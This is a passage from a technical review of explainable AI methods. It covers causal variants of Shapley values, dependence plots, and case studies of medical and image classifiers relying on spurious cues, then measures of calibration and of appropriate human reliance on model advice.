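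A real cause can also get a score with the wrong sign. In a second constructed example, the features are body mass index, blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar. Body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values linked a high index to a lower risk, because the index and the disease both affect the two sugar measurements. cc-Shapley gave the correct sign. Scoring each feature on its own would also avoid collider bias, but it would miss features that matter only in combination. For example, if an outcome occurs when exactly one of two coins lands heads, neither coin alone predicts it.

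To calculate cc-Shapley values, the user needs a causal graph of all the features and the outcome. The method assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes, which Martin and Haufe concede is usually an oversimplification. In tests on 3,000 random linear systems, an algorithm worked out the graph from the data, but such algorithms depend on special conditions, so the graph generally requires expert knowledge. Each feature must also have a fixed meaning, which rules out pixels. The basic version explains the outcome in the data and ignores the particular model, so it could give the scanner's serial number a sensible score even if the hospital's model misused it. For this reason, Gjølbye and colleagues use the model's output, arguing that using the true labels would explain the task instead of the model.

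### The dispute over missing features

Researchers disagree about which values SHAP should average over when features are missing. An observational Shapley value averages over values that normally go with the known features. An interventional Shapley value breaks that connection and takes the missing values from the whole population. For a known set S, the two averages are

observational: E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

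interventional: E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version using a model that outputs its first feature, f = x₁, and ignores its second, x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal and each is 1 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. When both are 1, the output is 1. The observational version then gives each feature 0.25, because learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 as well. The interventional version gives x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ nothing.

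Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational average and used the interventional one as a shortcut. Janzing and colleagues think that the shortcut was right, and that it is a mistake to try to "improve" it by modelling the relations between features. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, however the features are related outside the computer. In their experiments on linear models, the interventional scores came closer to the correct attributions. However, Janzing and colleagues defined a correct attribution as the feature's weight times its distance from the average. That definition gives zero to every feature the model ignores, and whether those features should get zero is the point in dispute.

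In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) object that the interventional version creates impossible people, such as a "husband" who has "never married", and that a model's output for them shows little about how it treats real people. For a model that predicted income from census data, the interventional scores showed that the model relied more on marital status than on "relationship". The observational scores for the two features were equal, because either one largely reveals the other.

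A hospital that wants to know whether its model uses the scanner's serial number should choose the interventional score, preferably with a check that the altered inputs are realistic. An observational score could assign importance to the serial number even if the model uses only severity, because the scanner used is correlated with how ill the patient is. "Interventional" refers to changing the model's input, not the patient.

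Neither the interventional nor the observational version solves the suppressor problem. The scores of +5 and −3 in the epilepsy example are interventional. If s and d are independent and have the same distribution, with mean zero, the observational scores are +2.25 and −0.25, so the noise sensor still gets a negative score.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) proposes scores that reflect how features affect one another in the world. It replaces the averages above with E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ], where setting a feature also changes whatever that feature affects. In one of the paper's examples, the season affects the temperature, and a model predicts bike rentals from the temperature alone.

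Suppose the model predicts 100 fewer rentals for every degree below the yearly average, and winter days are typically 10 degrees below it. On a mild winter day only 4 degrees below average, the prediction is 400 rentals below the average. The methods divide up those −400 rentals differently:

| Version | Question it answers | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Which inputs does the model itself use? | 0 | −400 |
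| Observational | How does learning this value change the expected output? | −500 | +100 |
| Causal | How would setting this feature in the world change the output, including through other features? | −500 | +100 |
| Asymmetric | What does this feature add once its known causes are given? | −1,000 | +600 |

The interventional scores describe the formula best, but they don't show that the day was warm for winter. The causal and observational scores agree here only because season affects temperature and not the reverse. If a model instead predicted hotel bookings from the season and ignored the temperature, the observational scores would still give temperature a nonzero score, while the causal scores would give it zero, because heating the air does not change the season. The data can look the same in both situations, so the user has to specify the causal direction.

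Heskes and colleagues also tested the method on bike rental data from Washington, D.C. They compared October 10 and December 3, 2012. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both days, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional scores were nearly the same for both days. The causal scores attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, and reflected the fact that 13 degrees is cool for October but warm for December.

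To compute these values without a complete causal graph, the user puts the features into groups and orders the groups so that causes come before effects, for example date first and weather second. The user must also state whether the features within a group are related through an unmeasured common cause or because they affect each other. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, lists the same requirements. The type of relationship within a group can change the scores. If obesity and sleep apnoea share a genetic cause, setting one doesn't change the other, but if each worsens the other, both can deserve credit.

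Even causal Shapley values explain the model's output, not the real outcome. When Martin and Haufe applied them to the diabetes example, breakfast still received a negative score. The score accurately describes the model, which does lower its estimate after a large breakfast, but it is wrong as a description of what causes diabetes.

Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues, use only the orders in which known causes join before their effects. They usually keep the observational average, so they can't be used to tell an effect from a link due to an unmeasured common cause. In the census model, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

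A weakness of the asymmetric version is that its scores can change when the user adds an arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model like the two coins, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets a score of 1/4. If the user adds an arrow from the first feature to the second with an effect of zero, the asymmetric scores become 0 and 1/2.

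### When a dependence plot shows a causal effect

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw one for the scanner, a program enters "portable" in all 1,000 records, runs the model and averages the outputs, then repeats the process with "fixed". For each value x of a feature X, the plot shows the average of g(x, C) over all records, where C is the model's other features.

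Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this is the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate causal effects without an experiment:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = average over C of E[Y | X = x, C]

The plot therefore equals the causal effect if the model accurately predicts the expected outcome and the other features are the right ones to adjust for. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, a tutorial on causal diagrams, requires that none of those features be an effect of X and that together they block every back-door path. A back-door path is a route between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow into X, and it usually means that the two have a common cause.

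In the hospital, severity is the only common cause of scanner choice and intensive care. If the model includes severity and has learned its effect correctly, the plot shows 12% for both scanners, which is correct. If the model has only the serial number, the plot shows 40% and 5%. Both plots describe their models accurately, but you can't tell from the second one that a common cause is missing.

Adding every available feature isn't safe. Zhao and Hastie examined fuel economy in 398 car models. The American cars had engines more than twice as large, on average, as the European and Japanese ones. Since a car's origin affects its engine size, a plot that holds engine size constant leaves out part of the effect of origin. Their plots still showed a small advantage for Japanese cars, but this is only the part of origin's effect that doesn't run through the other measured features. Adding a common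 effect can do more harm, as adding glucose did to the score for body mass index.

Zhao and Hastie's study of house prices in 506 areas around Boston shows how strong the assumptions behind a causal reading can be. To interpret the plot for air pollution causally, they assumed that pollution did not affect any other feature in the data and that those features blocked every back-door path. In the plot, prices barely changed with pollution until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and dropped after that. One of the three models also behaved oddly at levels between 0.6 and 0.7. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from an unmeasured factor.

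Even a correct causal effect may hold only under existing practice. Pneumonia patients with asthma got more aggressive treatment, so having asthma may really have lowered their risk of dying, and a plot could show this correctly. It would still be a terrible reason to send them home, because they would no longer get that treatment.

### Why partial causal knowledge is useful

One objection is that a user who can draw the causal graph hardly needs the explanation. If doctors already know that breakfast doesn't cause diabetes, they learn nothing new about the disease from a corrected score of zero. This is a good objection to using such scores to discover causes, since the method can only be as reliable as the graph. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits, and that an expert should check it first.

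The objection is weaker when the aim is to check a model. A doctor may know a lot about pneumonia without knowing which relationships the model has learned. The explanation shows those relationships, and the doctor compares them with what is already known.

Partial knowledge is often enough to reject a causal relationship. A doctor can use a single fact to dismiss the idea that a serial number makes patients ill, without a graph of everything else that affects them. Frye and colleagues give an example with simulated university admissions, in which women apply more often to the more competitive department. The user needs to know only that gender affects the choice of department, which in turn affects admission. By adding department before gender, the user can see whether gender still matters once the choice of department is known. Two datasets had almost the same admission figures for men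 and women, but gender's score was close to zero in the one where department explained the whole gap and clearly above zero in the one where men also benefited from unrecorded referrals.

Confirming a causal relationship requires much more than a high score and a dependence plot that slopes in the expected direction. Oxygen could have both because low oxygen leads to intensive care, or because an unmeasured illness lowers oxygen and separately leads to intensive care. To confirm the effect, the doctor would have to rule out every such common cause, and data from the same hospital may not be enough to do that.

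A feature that is not a cause may still be worth using in the model. The breakfast feature, unlike the serial number, should stay useful in other hospitals because it helps the model interpret glucose wherever food raises blood sugar in the same way.

Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, reviewed 51 publications and found three views of how explanations relate to causes. Some publications treat the lack of causal knowledge as a basic flaw in current explanations, some use explanations to find hypotheses worth testing, and others start from causal knowledge and build explanations on it. Carloni and colleagues prefer the third view. Users need less causal knowledge for the second, because a hypothesis can be useful before anyone knows the causal graph. Zhao and Hastie recommend using dependence plots to find hypotheses, then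 checking them with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

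## Catching a model that relies on a false cue

A doctor can use a single medical fact to reject an implausible relationship that a model has learned, but somebody has to notice the relationship first. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what went wrong.

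Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature one weight. The project also tested a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The records showed this pattern because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have denied these patients that care.

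The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also linked asthma to lower risk. They knew how to correct that, but they couldn't find out what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have linked pregnancy to lower risk if extra care had kept death rates low among pregnant women. The project therefore chose logistic regression. That model had also linked asthma to lower risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

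Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues applied the readable additive model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. The model had 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features. Its AUC on held-out patients was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and a random forest (0.846), a less readable method that combines many decision trees. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before changing either term.

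Someone can read a model's curve without knowing why the model learned it. Weld and Bansal suspected that doctors' behaviour explained the drop in risk after age 100. Caruana and colleagues think the drop probably arose by chance, because the data included very few patients that old.

### Repairing the model

Caruana and colleagues propose editing the asthma term, either by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

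Deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model is a worse repair. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and that 80 of those wheeze, as do 20 of the other 900. Because of intensive care, 5% of the patients with asthma die, compared with 10% of the rest. Within each group, wheezing makes no difference to the death rate. A model that has both features will lower its risk estimate for asthma and give wheezing no weight. If developers delete the asthma feature, the retrained model will lower its estimate for wheezing instead, because 6 of the 100 wheezing patients died, compared with 89 of the other 900 (9.9%). Most patients with asthma wheeze, so most will still get an estimate that is dangerously low.

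Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, advises developers to keep a suspect feature during training and remove its effect afterwards, because deleting it beforehand hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. In the example, setting the asthma term to zero after training gives patients with and without asthma the same estimate.

Setting the asthma term to zero works so well in the example because that term contained the whole error. In the real model, the terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain would still lower the predicted risk. If those terms also reflect extra care, part of the error would remain.

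In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model, using software that lets people redraw a model's curves. They set the effect of asthma to zero and called this a conservative choice, since patients with asthma may have an above-average risk. No one can tell from the records how far to raise the effect, because they mostly describe patients who got intensive treatment, and withholding that treatment to find out would be unethical.

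The software also shows which other features are unusually common among the patients an edit affects. When the team raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to match that of slightly younger ones, the edit mostly affected women. It also lowered the model's accuracy by 0.0004. Accuracy on old records is a poor guide to whether a repair like the asthma edit is good, because those records contain the pattern the edit is meant to remove.

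Weld and Bansal suggest instead adding a feature that records whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. After retraining, the model could link the lower risk to the care, and asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. This is only possible if the hospital recorded the care. Whether the model needs repair depends on its use. Caruana points out that an insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care can leave the asthma term alone.

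### Wolves in the snow

An image classifier has no asthma term to read, so people need another way to find the cue. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier made bad on purpose to test whether explanations would expose it. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

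Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue. Some of this improvement may have come from looking at the same pictures a second time. The cue was also fairly easy to spot, since nearly half the students had guessed it without help.

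The same researchers ran a more demanding check on the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", using 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on the newsgroup posts to 57.3% on the web pages. A second classifier, trained after the team had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. After seeing explanations of both, people recruited online were good at choosing the second classifier, even though the first had scored higher on the original test.

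### Chest X-rays

Much of the evidence in medical imaging comes from testing models at other hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

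The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC within each hospital was also much lower: 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Models trained on X-rays from just one of the hospitals scored about the same at that hospital (0.802 and 0.750). Combining the data had therefore hardly improved the model's ability to recognise pneumonia within a hospital, and the high overall score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network did this easily, identifying the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each.

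Zech and colleagues then varied how useful the hospital was as a cue, using training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one of them, the model scored higher on new images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence, because only the disease rates had changed. Zech and colleagues also made heat maps for the network that identified the hospital. The maps illustrated influential features, such as the markers that label left and right, but could not show whether the pneumonia model used them.

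DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a more extreme dataset, similar to those used for several published COVID-19 models. All 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and all of the more than 112,000 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The models lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from Spain.

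Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to turn a negative X-ray into a positive-looking one and vice versa, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation for images. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as the disease does, but also frequently added or removed markers.

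To test whether the models used the markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image as much.

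Without such a test, a heat map can only suggest that the model relies on a false cue. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), heat maps highlighted the lower lungs as well as tubes, heart monitor wires and annotations. The study describes the wires and annotations only as possible shortcuts.

### Planting a false cue

DeGrave and colleagues already had good reason to suspect their models. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't know what to look for. They planted three cues in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model meant to judge bone age could use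 the tag instead. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

Before looking at any explanations, they checked which models relied on a cue. They took images that a model had assigned to other categories, added the cue and measured how often the model switched to the cue's category. They classed a model as reliant if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then tested feature attributions, concept scores (which measure how strongly the output responds to an idea such as "stripes") and rankings of the training images that had most influenced an output.

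When the tester knew the cue and the image contained it, attributions and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. When the image did not contain the cue, the explanations did not conclusively show which models relied on it. A heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so a developer who checks the model on clean images will get no warning. Attributions also gave false alarms, highlighting cues that normal models did not use.

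Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw one of three types of explanation, and others saw only the predictions. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible false cues. None of the explanations helped the unwarned group detect the cue. There was evidence that concept scores helped the warned group, but only when the cue was visible. The students in the wolf experiment did much better, but both mistakes they saw already pointed to the snow.

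### Heat maps that follow whatever stands out

The false alarms also cast doubt on some well-known discoveries. Researchers call models that rely on false cues "Clever Hans" classifiers, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through a network to score each pixel. The heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one category than in the other, so they concluded that the classifier relied on it.

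Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether a heat map would highlight a watermark even if the model had not learned to use it. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. One had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one had it on half of each, and one had none. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on all three. The average AUCs confirm that only the networks trained on the uneven watermarks depended on them:

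| Watermarks in training | Test: uneven | Test: even | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven (80% of dogs, 20% of cats) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Even (50% of each) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The heat maps did not show this difference. Clark and colleagues used five attribution methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings from 2019, and measured how much importance each method assigned to the watermark's area compared with the whole picture. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. An edge detector produced similar maps. The map of the horse picture might therefore have looked much the same even if the classifier had never learned to use the watermark.

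A heat map can still be right to highlight the watermark. Networks that had never seen one in training did slightly worse when test pictures had them, so the watermark affected their outputs. Networks trained on evenly spread watermarks might use one as a suppressor, to cancel its effect on the image of the animal underneath. The comparison also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against an answer. But a developer who sees a bright watermark on a heat map can't tell why it is highlighted, and would need new training data only if the network had learned a false cue.

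### Explanations made of concepts

A heat map also leaves the viewer to work out what a highlighted region means. Concept-based explanations use ideas people can name, such as "forest" or "harbour". In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for sets of concepts that determine an image classifier's answer.

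The user supplies a list of concepts. For each one, the method uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in the same numerical form, to help find a matching pattern in the classifier's internal numbers. It then erases concepts from the classifier's representation of a picture and checks whether the answer changes. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the answer when the method erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer. Both kinds of set must be minimal, meaning they no longer work if any concept is left out.

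Suppose a classifier answers "deer" whenever it finds antlers or a forest, and a picture has both. Antlers alone and forest alone are each abductive explanations. The only contrastive explanation is the two together, because erasing just one leaves the answer unchanged. Erasing one concept at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

With 20 concepts, there are more than a million combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues avoid checking them all by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original answer, so they can check each set of concepts with a single run.

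In their examples, "harbour" alone was enough for the answer "ship" in some pictures, and "forest" alone for "deer" in others. A person can then judge which sets are plausible. A harbour is a poor reason for calling something a ship, as snow is for calling something a wolf. This is better evidence of reliance than a heat map, because the method changes the classifier's internal representation and measures the effect. However, erasing one concept may also alter others, and the search can't find a cue that nobody put on the list.

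### Explanations compared with other tests

A test at another site can reveal a problem before anyone has guessed the cue. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana would have been just as visible if the cue had been a marker, a scanner or something nobody had thought of. But the drop doesn't identify the cause. The new patients may be harder to diagnose, or the new hospital may define the disease differently. DeGrave and colleagues had to check this by counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, and they found that the gap remained.

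A test with too few cases can also miss a real drop in performance. The Indiana data included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The model trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays scored 0.802 there and 0.756 in Indiana, but the confidence interval for the Indiana score ran from 0.674 to 0.838. Zech and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the model really performed worse in Indiana.

Even a large test at another site will miss a cue that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model can use sex as a cue and score well at both. The asthma pattern would also pass a test at any hospital that treats patients with asthma aggressively. The readable model revealed that pattern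 without data from anywhere else, though recognising the danger took medical knowledge.

Removing or swapping a cue gives the most direct evidence that a model relies on it, but somebody has to suspect the cue first. The measured effect also depends on how they change the cue. In the watermark study, removing the watermark from every test picture lowered the AUC of the networks that relied on it by 0.06, while spreading it evenly over cats and dogs lowered the AUC by 0.13. When no picture has a watermark, the network gives every picture a somewhat lower dog score, so the ranking changes less. When half the cats have one, many of them move above dogs without one in the ranking. A developer who only deletes the cue may therefore underestimate how much the model depends on it.

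Explanations are most useful for suggesting which cues to test. DeGrave and colleagues used all three checks. The Spanish data revealed a problem, the heat maps and altered X-rays pointed to the markers, and the swap confirmed that the models used them. A blurred background or a slight difference between scanners may never show up clearly in an explanation. Even then, developers can make the disease equally common at each hospital in the training data, as Zech and colleagues did, so that recognising the hospital no longer helps the model.

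## How an explanation could show when to rely on an output

A doctor deciding whether to act on a single output can't run the tests that developers use to confirm that a model relies on a false cue. An explanation can help if it tends to look different when the output is wrong and the doctor notices the difference. The model's confidence score is a more direct clue, so an explanation has to add information that the score doesn't provide.

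### Calibration of the model and of the user

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p of its confidence score,

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p

Few cases have exactly the same score, so researchers put cases with similar scores into groups. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

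Here n_b is the number of cases in group b, N is the total number of cases, acc(b) is the share of outputs in the group that are right, and conf(b) is the group's average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Average confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 98% | 0 points |

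The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The model is right 80 times, although its scores imply 85.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) but be poorly calibrated for some groups. If outputs with 70% confidence are right 90% of the time for young patients and 50% of the time for an equal number of old patients, they are right 70% of the time overall, so the measured gap is zero. Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful. If a model gave 60% confidence whenever it was right and 55% whenever it was wrong, a user who noticed the pattern could catch every error.

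The same definition applies to users if p is their own confidence that the advice is right. A doctor who sees a well-calibrated confidence of 60% may still feel almost certain because a heat map highlights the lung. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate a mistaken belief about how often the model is right from a poor choice about whether to follow it in a particular case. Telling users the model's test accuracy might correct the belief, but improving the choice might take better incentives, more careful thought or a better display of the evidence.

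### Three ways to notice an error

*The user spots a wrong step.* If an explanation shows that a diagnosis of lung cancer depends on a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt it. This only works if the explanation is faithful and includes the faulty part, and if the doctor knows enough to recognise the fault. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that this clue can fail. A model can be wrong for a credible reason, for example when it predicts that a patient with low oxygen will need intensive care and the patient recovers without it. It can also be right for a bad reason, for example when it predicts that a patient will deteriorate because the scan came from the portable machine, since that patient may really be about to deteriorate. A doctor who sees that the reason is bad must still assess the patient from scratch.

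Designers can also remove the clue by accident. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospital screens show only highly relevant factors that users can act on, with others at most as optional context. Ward staff can't act on a scanner's serial number, so a screen designed this way could leave out the one entry that would reveal the problem.

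*The evidence looks weak or divided.* If six of the ten most similar patients needed intensive care, the doctor has less reason to rely on an alert than if all ten did. The explanation must show the evidence on both sides, which Grad-CAM does not, and the user must know which conflicts matter. In the epilepsy example, the second sensor only cancelled noise, so the scores of +5 and −3 were not conflicting evidence, even though they look like it.

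Explanations could help a user learn where the model fails. After many alerts, a doctor might notice that those based mainly on age are often false. This requires that errors follow a pattern, that the same fault produces similar explanations each time, and that the doctor finds out which alerts were false. It also takes time. If only 5% of alerts are based mainly on age, the doctor will see about five of them in the first 100 alerts, too few to estimate how often they are false.

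Users also have their own expectations. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a study in which people thought aloud as they made decisions, identifies intuitions about the likely outcome, the features and the model's limits. A user who already expects a different outcome may reject the advice without using the explanation.

A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from an explanation, as Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. The explanation z is computed from the input x and the output ŷ, so for anyone who already has both, it adds no information about the true state s:

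P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ)

The proof assumes that the reasoner sees the whole input and knows exactly how inputs, outputs and outcomes are related. A real doctor may never look at the serial number, and can't work out what thousands of pixels imply. An explanation can help by drawing attention to information the doctor has overlooked.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also estimated how much four kinds of explanation would help a perfect reasoner who saw only the explanation. The task was to decide from hospital records and chest X-rays whether a patient should have a biopsy. Showing similar cases was more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all four kinds were much less informative than the patient's own data, so a doctor would still have to go back to the X-ray to get the full benefit.

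### Counting good and bad reliance

Suppose a model gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. Rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite answer, so a user who rejects wrong advice gets the case right. The table compares a user who sees no explanation with users who see one of two kinds.

| Condition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
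| No explanation | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 of 80 (85%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 68 + 3 = 71 |
| Informative explanation | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 68 + 12 = 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises the score by nine, but the user still can't tell right advice from wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the expected accuracy of such a user as

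(1 − m) + (2m − 1) × A

where m is the model's accuracy and A is the share of advice that the user accepts. With m = 0.8, accepting another 10% of the advice adds six points, whatever the reason for accepting it. For a group of patients on whom the model was right only 40% of the time, the same persuasion would lower the score from 46 to 43.

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so measuring it requires the acceptance rates for both right and wrong advice. Overreliance, the share of wrong advice that the user accepts, rises from 70% to 85% with the persuasive explanation and falls to 40% with the informative one. Accuracy alone doesn't measure overreliance, because a user who accepted everything would score 80, the same as the user with the informative explanation, but would catch none of the model's errors.

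Trust ratings don't solve the problem. Schoeffer and colleagues define trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and note that people can have either without the other. A doctor short of time may follow a system they distrust. In the example, either explanation might raise trust, so a higher rating would not show which one the user had seen. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that evaluations include objective performance and how well users recover from the model's errors.

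Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a single measure of the quality of reliance. It runs from 0 for the worst score possible at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. The three users in the table would get 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The two acceptance rates are easier to interpret than this measure, because neither of the first two users can tell right advice from wrong, yet the drop from 0.3 to 0.2 could look like a loss of judgement.

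### What the user would have decided alone

Acceptance rates don't show whether the advice helped. Suppose the user with the informative explanation answers every case before seeing the advice and gets 80 right, including 64 that the model also gets right. The user and the model then disagree in 32 cases, and each is right in 16 of them. After seeing the advice, the user switches to the model's answer eight times, four times correctly and four times wrongly. As in the table, the user has accepted right advice 68 times and wrong advice 8 times. But the user still has 80 right answers, the same number as before the advice, so the model and its explanation added nothing.

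For this reason, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) infers reliance only from cases in which the user and the model disagree at first. Relative AI reliance is how often a user who starts out wrong and gets correct advice switches to the correct answer, here 4 of 16 cases (25%). Relative self-reliance is how often a user who starts out right and gets wrong advice keeps their answer, here 12 of 16 cases (75%).

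In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty collected an initial answer, but only ten used these two relative measures. One drawback of collecting an initial answer is that people may become attached to it. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions don't include this step.

Luck also affects any measure based on outcomes. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which a model gives the same advice. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, accepting the advice counts as appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the user followed the model when it was *expected* to do better than the user. Outcome measures are still useful for comparing large groups of users, since luck tends to average out, but they are a poor way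 to judge a doctor's decision about a single patient.

Guo, Wu and colleagues measure this by comparing the user with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose that information always showed who was right in the 32 disputed cases. The ideal decision-maker would follow the model in 16 of them and score 96 overall, since the user and the model are both wrong in only four cases. If it could follow the model only eight times, as often as the user did, it would score 88. The user scored 80, so eight of the 16 lost points come from following the model too rarely and the other eight from following it in the wrong cases. A persuasive explanation might recover some of the points lost by following the model too rarely, but the user can recover the rest only by getting better at telling when the model is right.

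### Making an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help a user and a model together outperform either one alone only to the extent that they let the user verify the model's answer. Their main example is a model that judges whether a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the model or solve the maze. If the model draws its path, the user can quickly check whether the path crosses a wall.

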